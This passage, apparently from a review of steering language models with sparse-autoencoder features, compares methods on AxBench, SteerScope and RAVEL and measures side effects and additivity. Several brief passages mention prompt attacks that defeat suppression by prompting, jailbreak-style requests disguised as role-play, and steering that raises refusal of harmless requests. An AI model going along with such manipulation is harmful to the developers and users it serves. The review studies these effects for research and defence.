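An answer that clearly contains the concept (2) and addresses the instruction (2) but reads awkwardly (1) scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, although the ordinary average of its three ratings would be 1.33. A method with a low average score can therefore still succeed occasionally. For example, a method that scores 1.5 on 11% of answers and 0 on the rest averages 0.165.

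GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect judge, but people did not agree with each other any better. When five people each rated 30 steered answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the model's. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by a language model, to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
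| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations at several layers | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small number of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Uses the feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best separates examples with and without the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

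Prompting scored an average of 0.894 across both models, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.165 for SAE features. Prompting ranked first except at layer 10 of the smaller model, where it scored 0.698 and LoReFT scored 0.701.

SAE-A used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected the concept, but it did no better than SAE features chosen without labels. A lack of labelled examples therefore doesn't seem to explain why SAE features did worse than difference-in-means vectors. The result suggests that features that detect a concept well are often ineffective for steering, as with the "unknown entity" feature that Galeone and colleagues amplified without effect.

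The benchmark may also have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each concept came from an automatic description of a feature. If the description was wrong, SAE steering used a feature that had little to do with the concept. The other methods didn't have this problem, since they learned from examples written to fit the description.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025) attributes the poor results to the choice of features. It separates input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To tell them apart, it first multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, then lists the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also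 appear in this list.

The output score comes from an intervention. The team gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then measured the rise in

(1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

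One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

On AxBench, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.470 at layer 31. These scores are about three times those that AxBench reported for SAEs, but filtering the features accounts for only part of the gain. When the team reran the benchmark without filtering, the scores were 0.293 and 0.387, so about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 was present without it. The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this part of the gain.

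The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, whereas the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. In a separate random sample of features, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. An operator whose concept belongs to a rejected feature still needs another method. The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them. The test probably works best for concepts tied to particular words, such as hair, because it measures a rise in specific tokens. It may miss features for concepts such as caution, which a model can express in many ways.

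In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the descriptions as well as the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, then chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features scored about as well on AxBench's measure as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still did better.

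Features and prompting scored nearly the same when only the concept was rated, which suggests that the features brought in the right topic but made the answers less fluent or relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also found that dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to have mattered more in their experiment.

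However, Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were easier than AxBench's. They required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts, which favoured popular subjects, and prompting also scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's original concepts. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the easier topics. They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that were clearly about the right topic.

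Because of feature splitting, even a well-chosen feature may cover only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding features whose directions resemble that of a classifier trained to detect a behaviour can improve steering, compared with using only the features most strongly associated with the behaviour. The classifier-like features were about as effective as the most strongly associated ones.

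### Building a vector from features

An operator can also use features to design a new steering vector instead of looking for one feature that works. Chalnev and colleagues developed a method for this in 2024, called SAE-targeted steering. They generated text with and without a steering vector, ran both sets of text through an SAE and recorded how much the average value of each feature had changed. They did this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear rule,

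ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, and b is the part of the change that does not depend on the vector. To strengthen feature j, they used

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

According to the rule, the first term is the direction that raises feature j the most for a given length. Subtracting the second term counteracts the changes in b, such as a rise in very common features.

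One benchmark compared SAE-targeted steering with other methods on nine topics and styles, including London, weddings and anger. The base version of Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was. The score was the product of the two ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With each method at its best steering strength, SAE-targeted steering scored highest on seven of the nine tasks. For London, it scored 0.575, while the London feature's decoder direction scored 0.007 and a difference-in-means vector scored 0.009.

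Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, removed the need to choose the target feature by hand. They computed a difference in means on feature values instead of raw activations. Then they discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens, along with features that respond mainly to the start of a text. They kept the largest remaining differences and used Chalnev and colleagues' linear rule to find a vector that would produce them. The average scores over the nine tasks were:

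| Method | Chalnev and colleagues, 2B | Soo and colleagues, 2B | Soo and colleagues, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.123 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| One feature's decoder direction | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | – | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Designed vectors clearly beat both simpler methods in the small model. Their lead was smaller in the larger model, where Soo and colleagues' method came first on only four of the nine tasks and difference in means came first on three. The score for difference-in-means vectors nearly doubled between the two studies of the 2B model, even though the tasks were the same, so small gaps in such tests are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Neither study tested prompting.

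In these methods, the SAE helps measure what a vector does, and the vector need not match any single feature. This weakens the case for using a dictionary as a ready-made set of controls, but the methods remain partly interpretable because the operator can see which features the vector was meant to change. A drawback is that the linear rule needs new data for every layer.

Methods from 2026 also combine many features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimised sparse features of a model's attention queries to steer its writing towards six levels of thinking, such as "understand" and "create". The method had the best AxBench-style score on five of the six levels. For "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for a difference-in-means vector. The same optimisation without sparse features scored 0.907, so most of the gain over the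 difference-in-means vector came from the optimisation.

In November 2026, Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, proposed choosing features by how often they are active. If a feature is active on a fraction p of the tokens in one dataset and q in another, the average information its activity gives about which dataset a token came from is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

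with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). A rise from 2% to 10% gives 0.0154. A rise from 50% to 58% gives only 0.0032, so the same difference counts for nearly five times as much in a rare feature. The method adds up these values over all features and picks a combination that it predicts will bring the model's activity closest to that of the target text. It excludes features that would push the model too far from ordinary text.

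Morise asked models to write one question about a topic and steered them towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes or evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method beat an earlier SAE method for six of the seven kinds. In Gemma 2 9B, it also beat a prompt for five of the seven. This is some of the best evidence that features can control the function of a text as well as its topic. But each vector for Gemma combined 100 features, which makes the edit harder to interpret. Morise also reported each method's best result over a range of strengths, which gave steering an advantage over the fixed prompt.

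### Where feature steering stands in late 2026

Trained steering vectors have improved faster on AxBench than SAE features have. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors to make answers containing a concept more likely than answers without it, and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, then trained the strength together with the direction and added the vector at only a few tokens of the prompt. Their table combines new and earlier results:

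| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Trained vector, a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| SAE features with high output scores | – | 0.546 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |

The best trained vectors beat prompting in two of the three models, though the test on Qwen used only 100 concepts. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reported still higher scores on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, with 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a lighter method it calls a shift adapter. Prompting no longer beats every other method on AxBench, but the methods that now beat it learn from examples of each concept. SAE features still score below those methods. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, even neurons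 chosen without training steered about as well as trained methods.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a broader benchmark whose results are less favourable to all kinds of activation steering. It covers 23 methods and 15 measures, including tests of knowledge, safety and bias. For each method with an adjustable strength, it plots how strongly the target concept appears against the average of 11 side effects. No activation steering method made the concept appear more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. This held in over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the side effects.

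SteerScope also tested whether steering towards a concept still worked when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. In Gemma 2 2B, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while difference-in-means vectors kept 46%. With these vectors, the concept appeared about as often as in English, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. Yang and colleagues left out methods that improved the overall English score by less than 0.1, and neither SAE method appears in their table.

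These SAE results use the two feature selection methods from the original AxBench, which pick one feature by its description or by how well it detects a concept. SteerScope confirms that both methods work badly. It did not include selection by output score, SAE-targeted steering or Feature Guided Activation Additions, so it doesn't show how these improved methods compare with prompting when side effects are taken into account.

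### Why strength must be matched

AxBench tests each method at its best steering strength, which is a fair way to measure how well the method can perform. But a fair comparison of two edits' side effects requires matching the edits in size, since a weak edit may have few side effects only because it does little. The edits could be matched, for example, by the length of the vector added to the activations or by the size of the change in the model's output.

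In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that this choice can change the result. They took pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tried to switch the model's next word between "is" and "are". To do so, they subtracted the values of 12 features in one sentence from their values in the other, decoded the difference into a vector and added that vector to the activations.

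They made two versions of each edit from the same features. One used the feature values computed by the SAE's encoder. The other used values that a separate calculation had refitted to reconstruct the activations at least as accurately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version changed the answer in 175 of 304 cases. The team then rescaled the refitted version to match it in two ways:

- Matching the total length of the edits lost 11 of the 175 changes and added one elsewhere.
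- Matching the size of the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens lost none and added none.

The size of that change was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Refitting appears to make the features slightly less effective when vectors are matched by length, but appears to make no difference when they are matched by their effect on the output. Vectors of equal length can have unequal effects because the model responds more strongly to some directions, and at some tokens, than others.

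Matching outputs is not always better. It uses the same output that the experiment studies, including the probabilities of "is" and "are", so some of the agreement is built in. In 24 cases with a choice between "himself" and "herself", matching the length of the edit at each token separately gave the closest agreement. Zhang and colleagues caution that the encoder's version is a point of reference, not the correct answer. Studies should therefore state their matching rule and check whether the conclusion holds under another. Plotting results across many strengths, as SteerScope does, also avoids relying on a single setting.

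### What the benchmarks measure and leave out

A high AxBench score means a method can make one concept appear in short answers to requests that usually have nothing to do with it. One of the simpler prompts in SteerScope, taken from AxBench, is an instruction to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question". Developers rarely want this behavior, which is close to what Golden Gate Claude did. The task also suits prompting, because instruction-tuned models are trained to follow instructions.

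The scores provide little evidence of isolation. The judge checks whether an answer is on the same topic as the instruction but not how informative it is, so a fluent wrong answer can get full marks. Some trained vectors that Bao and colleagues tested scored well on AxBench but made the model much worse at school mathematics. SteerScope tests many more abilities but averages most of the results into one number, which can hide a large loss in one area.

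AxBench and SteerScope steer towards one concept at a time, so they don't test additivity. Steering with a vector that combines 100 features for one purpose doesn't test it either, because the method selects those features to work together.

The original AxBench also did not test suppression, although developers often want to stop a behaviour rather than add one. A feature that brings up a topic when strengthened may not suppress it when removed. Wu and colleagues added a suppression test in 2025. Attacks written into the prompt defeated suppression by prompting, but their trained vectors kept suppressing the concepts. Bao and colleagues found that prompting was the weakest way to keep a concept in the model's answers when the user's instructions told the model to avoid it. Prompting's lead on AxBench may therefore not extend to cases where a user is working against the developer. Both results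 come from vectors trained on examples of each concept, so they don't show that SAE features would work as well.

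## Measurements of side effects when one feature is changed

The steering benchmarks mostly measure whether a concept appears in a model's answers. Testing isolation also requires measuring what else the edit changes. Researchers run the model on the same prompts with and without the edit and compare:

- the intended effect, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests
- unrelated behaviour, such as its answers to political questions
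- general ability, usually its accuracy on standard tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

Side effects are easiest to miss in behaviours close to the intended one. Goyal and Daumé therefore distinguish three kinds of specificity in steering. For example, an operator might steer a model to refuse less because it wrongly refuses harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" General specificity means that the model remains fluent and can still do arithmetic. Control specificity means that it still refuses harmful requests. Robustness means that it keeps refusing them when an attacker disguises them, for example as a role-play. Testing arithmetic alone would miss failures of control specificity and robustness, which matter most in this case.

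### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, designed a test that scores an edit's intended effect and its side effects together. Their dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, continent and language. To test a feature that supposedly represents a city's continent, they take three steps:

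1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" with the feature set to the value from Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia".
3. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts where the chosen attribute changes to the new value, and the Iso score is the share where the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

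score = ½(Cause + Iso)

The model produced the swapped value itself, so the test avoids the extreme settings common in steering. But only an average score well above 50% is evidence of isolation. If the model answers every unedited question correctly, an edit that does nothing has an Iso score of 100% and so averages at least 50%. An edit that turns every attribute of Paris into that of Tokyo also averages 50%.

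Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using cities and other entities, or prompts, that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Everything at the entity's last token | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE | Features that a classifier uses to identify the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Differential Binary Masking | Coordinates chosen by training on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
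| Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | A group of directions trained on swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE features scored just under 50%, so this experiment provides no evidence that they isolated the attributes. Part of the reason may be that the team replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. Multi-task DAS also had a large advantage because it was trained to do exactly what the test measures. Its success shows that Llama 2 represents many attributes separately enough for a fairly clean edit, and that the SAE did not find the right directions.

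Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. All five supervised methods struggled to change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without changing its longitude. Separating attributes may not always be desirable. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but the test counts that as a side effect.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test with better dictionaries, using public SAEs and a trained mask to choose which features to swap. At the best layer of Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored 72% for continent, 56% for country and 59% for language, while DAS scored 85%, 67% and 70%. The same kind of mask over the plain coordinates of the residual stream scored 71%, 65% and 58%, so SAE features were no better overall than coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did worse than coordinates on all three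 attributes. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are arbitrary axes, so merely matching them in Gemma is a poor result for SAE features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports a higher score for a 65,000-feature SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.706 overall and 0.676 for Cause, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the attributes that should have stayed the same changed. The overall score barely varied across five random seeds. Targeted Probe Perturbation, another common test of isolation, did much worse in the same audit. It removes the features most important to a classifier for one concept, then compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to classifiers for other concepts. With 500 features removed, its scores fell as SAEs received more training, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop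 using it.

Side effects depend partly on the SAE's design. In *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored best on RAVEL. With most other designs, larger dictionaries tended to isolate concepts worse, possibly because of feature splitting. RAVEL scores were also higher for SAEs with more than 400 active features per token. Researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200 because the features are then easier to interpret, but choosing settings for interpretability may make side effects worse.

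Features may score well without being meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of partly random SAE. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. The second let them move only slightly (cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values). The third kept a random encoder fixed, so training could not choose which patterns activated each feature. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

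RAVEL edits sets of features and uses labelled data to choose each set. Choosing well from more than 70,000 directions may matter more than what each direction means. The result undermines the argument that editing learned features is cleaner because they match the model's own concepts, though this might not matter to an operator who only wants a clean edit.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

RAVEL measures short factual answers. In the best-known measurements of broader behaviour, from late 2024, researchers changed one feature at a time. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, all from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The team added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured bias with BBQ, a question-answering test that covers nine kinds of social bias, and political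 leanings with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They checked general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

For all 29 features, general ability held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5, which the team called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range. Surprisingly, the same range suited every feature, which suggests that the damage at high strengths depends more on the size of the edit than on the concept.

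Edits within the range still had side effects. Raising the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The pro-life feature did not appear to be active in text about immigration, so examining the texts that activated it would not have revealed this effect.

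Whether this counts as a failure of isolation depends on what the operator wants. People's opinions on abortion and immigration are correlated, and a model that has learned this may reasonably infer one from the other. Anthropic also suggests that correlations between the concepts may explain the result. The side effect is still a problem for an operator who wants to change only the answers on abortion.

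The two edits that were probably the most practical in the study worked because their effects were broad. Strengthening a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with reductions of 17% for age and 7% for disability, and did not lower accuracy on BBQ. Editing a feature for "neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

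In a small comparison on abortion and immigration, prompts had about as many off-target effects as features did, so the evidence does not show that feature steering is less precise than prompting. The measurements were noisy because the team estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. The team also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered.

A lower bias score can be misleading as well. In experiments on steering in general, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. A score that combines these effects can improve even when the edit has not reduced bias.

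### Refusal and general ability in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much larger side effects. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which of their SAE's 24,576 features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to a high value and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 other questions. They preserved the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error cannot explain the side effects.

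The table compares two settings of this feature to a system prompt that instructed the model to consider safety. The requests come from WildGuard, a collection that includes many attempts to trick a model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Measure | No edit | Safety prompt | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
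| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature worked for its purpose and also made the model harder to manipulate over several turns. At the higher setting, the average success rate of such attacks fell from 55.9% to 32.6%, though the safety prompt lowered it more, to 29.4%. But the higher setting made the model refuse most harmless requests and more than halved its accuracy in school mathematics. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the model kept only about a quarter of its margin over guessing.

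Accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the model was refusing to answer the test questions, which could have explained the drop, and found no refusals. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

One explanation for the loss of accuracy, which O'Brien and colleagues consider, is that refusal and general ability share some internal mechanisms. Another is that any change of this size would do similar damage. To distinguish between these, they clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. This could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did, and the model once claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. That favours the second explanation, at least for this SAE. The team did not try random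 directions of the same length, which would have been a more direct test.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) did include such a control, although in a different model and without measuring general ability. The study steered Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions at each of three layers, at strengths typical of its feature edits. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions, depending on the layer, changed the model's answers consistently enough to pass the study's filter for real features. Most of these changes followed no clear pattern across different kinds of prompt, whereas most real features that passed the filter had a recognisable effect. Some apparent side effects of a particular feature may therefore come from the size of the edit alone.

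O'Brien and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9% and lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a request is safe. This would leave most ordinary questions unaffected, but the model would still be less capable whenever steering was on.

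These results come from one small SAE per model, and the main ones from an early layer of Phi-3 Mini, which the team chose because its training loss was lowest. A better SAE or a later layer might do less damage. But two years later, the SteerScope benchmark found the same kind of trade-off across a wide range of steering methods.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

If features differ in how cleanly they steer, an operator could save time by identifying the clean ones in advance. Duan tested this in June 2026 on 300 features in each of four models. The idea starts from a simple approximation. Suppose φⱼ(h) is the value of feature j at a later layer when the activation being edited is h. Adding a small multiple α of a direction d changes that value by about

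Δφⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

where the gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. An edit should therefore disturb many later features if its direction overlaps with many of these gradients. Computing every gradient would be expensive, so Duan used cheaper statistics that do not require any steering:

- Decoder geometry, including crowding, which measures how much a feature's direction overlaps with those of its nearest neighbours.
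- How often and how strongly the feature is active.
- How many other features tend to be active at the same time.
- How much the feature's direction would change the scores of possible next tokens if it went straight to the model's output.

Duan then steered with each feature on Wikipedia passages and measured two properties. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the edit's effect on token scores in one passage and its mean effect over all passages. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05. In some comparisons, Duan divided this number by the size of the change in token scores, so that an edit would not appear to have few side effects just because it was weak.

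A regression on the statistics other than activation strength ranked unseen features moderately well. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed | Best single predictor of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on token scores |
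| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on token scores |

In GPT-2, crowding mattered most, as the theory of interference suggests it should. But in Pythia, geometry alone barely predicted how many later features would change, with a correlation of 0.09. An operator would have to fit a new regression for each model, and probably for each dictionary.

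Correlations of this size are strong enough to draw up a shortlist of features. On new passages, the features that Duan's method predicted to be clean in Llama had about 26% less collateral spread for the same effect than those it predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, the predicted-clean features were more stable but did not have significantly less collateral spread. In GPT-2, they were better on both measures. In Gemma, their only advantage was 4% less collateral spread.

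The stability figures are less encouraging. If an edit had the same effect in every passage, the average cosine, ignoring sign, would be 1. For the predicted-clean features it was 0.88 in Pythia and 0.61 in GPT-2, but only 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma. In the two larger models, adding the same vector changed the token scores quite differently from one passage to the next. Some of this variation is expected, because Duan deliberately included passages where the feature was not naturally active, but an operator who steers on every token would also be editing such passages.

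Collateral spread is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it counts reasonable knock-on effects along with unwanted ones. Duan did not test whether changing the features predicted to be clean did less damage to mathematics or factual knowledge. Repeating the experiments on Phi-3 Mini with features chosen by these predictions would show whether the predictions are useful in practice.

### Whether removing a feature removes the behaviour

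An edit can also fail by doing too little. Danilov and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its usual assistant persona and the characters it plays, such as a janitor or a talking dog. Strengthening some features produced clear changes. One, for example, made every character validate and comfort the user. But in a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

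Danilov and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, several features may carry parts of the same concept, so the others remain when one is removed. They assume that two or three features typically share a concept, based on measurements of feature splitting in similar SAEs. Second, the model may store the same information at several tokens and recover it from one of the others. They did not test either explanation.

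When features are redundant, strengthening one can produce a behaviour even though removing it would not stop that behaviour. Suppose that three features contribute to a comforting tone, and that the model comforts the user whenever their values add up to more than 1.5. If each has the value 1, the total is 3. Removing any one leaves 2, so the tone remains, and at least two must be removed to stop it. In a text where all three are at 0, however, adding 2 to any one of them is enough to produce the tone.

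Danilov and colleagues therefore relied on steering in both directions. To suppress a behaviour, they subtracted twice the feature's peak value at every token, even where the feature was not active. This is a much larger edit than removal, and it can cancel the contributions of other features that point in similar directions. For example, two features are active when the model speaks in character. Suppressing either moved the model back towards its usual assistant voice, and suppressing both had the strongest effect.

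This makes it hard for an operator to remove a behaviour completely without affecting anything else. Removing one feature may leave the behaviour intact, while pushing strongly against it is more likely to work but also to disturb something else. Removing all the features that share the concept may be a better compromise. Marks and colleagues took a similar approach when they removed 55 features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Such an edit would still leave information in the reconstruction residual, and the operator would have to measure the side effects of removing the whole group.

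## Experiments on changing several features at once

An operator may change several features at once to remove every feature that shares a concept, or to combine edits with different purposes, such as reducing flattery and increasing caution. It would help to predict the joint effect from the effects of the separate changes. The changes add up exactly in the edited activation, but later layers can make the joint effect on the output differ from the sum of the separate effects.

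### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, propose a way to measure how far effects depart from a sum. For one prompt, they choose K features. They write g(S) for some measured behaviour when the features in the set S keep their values and the other chosen features drop to zero. They then look for the additive formula

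c + Σᵢ eᵢ (summing over the features i in S)

that best fits g over all 2ᴷ possible sets. It has one constant c and one number eᵢ for each feature. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this formula misses:

residual = (mean squared error of the best additive formula) / (variance of g)

A residual of 0 means the effects add perfectly, and a residual of 1 means the formula does no better than always predicting the average.

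Suppose there are two features, and the behaviour measures 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The best additive formula has c = −0.25 and gives each feature an effect of 1.5:

| Features kept | Measured | Best additive formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

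The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the measured values is 1.1875, so the residual, which is their ratio, is about 0.053. For two features, the mean squared error always equals the squared interaction divided by 16. Here the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. With more features, each pair contributes such a term, with its interaction averaged over all settings of the other features. Each group of three contributes a similar term, divided by 64 instead of 16.

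Predictions from single-feature tests can be far off even when the residual is as low as 0.053. In this example, an operator who had tested each feature alone would predict 1 + 1 = 2 for both together, but the true value is 3, which is 50% higher. The best additive formula comes much closer because it uses all four measurements, including the joint one. A low residual therefore shows that a good additive formula exists, but an operator may not be able to find it by testing features one at a time. With 16 features the prediction error can be much larger, because there are 120 pairs whose small interactions can add up when all the features change together.

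### Removing features that are already active

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested six behaviours: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying who received something, and comparing two numbers. They used 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For every prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. There are 65,536 ways to keep or remove 16 features, so they sampled 384 of them, fitted the formula to 256 and tested it on the other 128. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction residual.

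The typical residual was small in every setting, from 0.015 to 0.082. In a test on 150 prompts per setting, the additive formula also ranked the held-out combinations almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. But it was wrong 5% to 13% of the time, depending on the setting, about whether a combination would strengthen or weaken the behaviour compared with the unedited model.

Most of the scores were differences between the logits of two possible next tokens, which are log-odds. Effects may add on this scale but not in probabilities, as with the two edits that each add 2 to the log-odds of refusal.

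To find out whether the features themselves deserve credit, Ma and colleagues compared them with random rotations. A rotation mixes the 16 contributions into 16 new pieces that have the same sum and span the same part of activation space. If additivity depended only on that space and on the later layers, the pieces should combine as well as the features. The features had lower residuals in all 18 settings, though by very different margins:

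| Setting | SAE features | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
| Gemma 3 4B, recalling a fact | 0.0556 | 0.0943 |
| Gemma 3 4B, identifying the recipient | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

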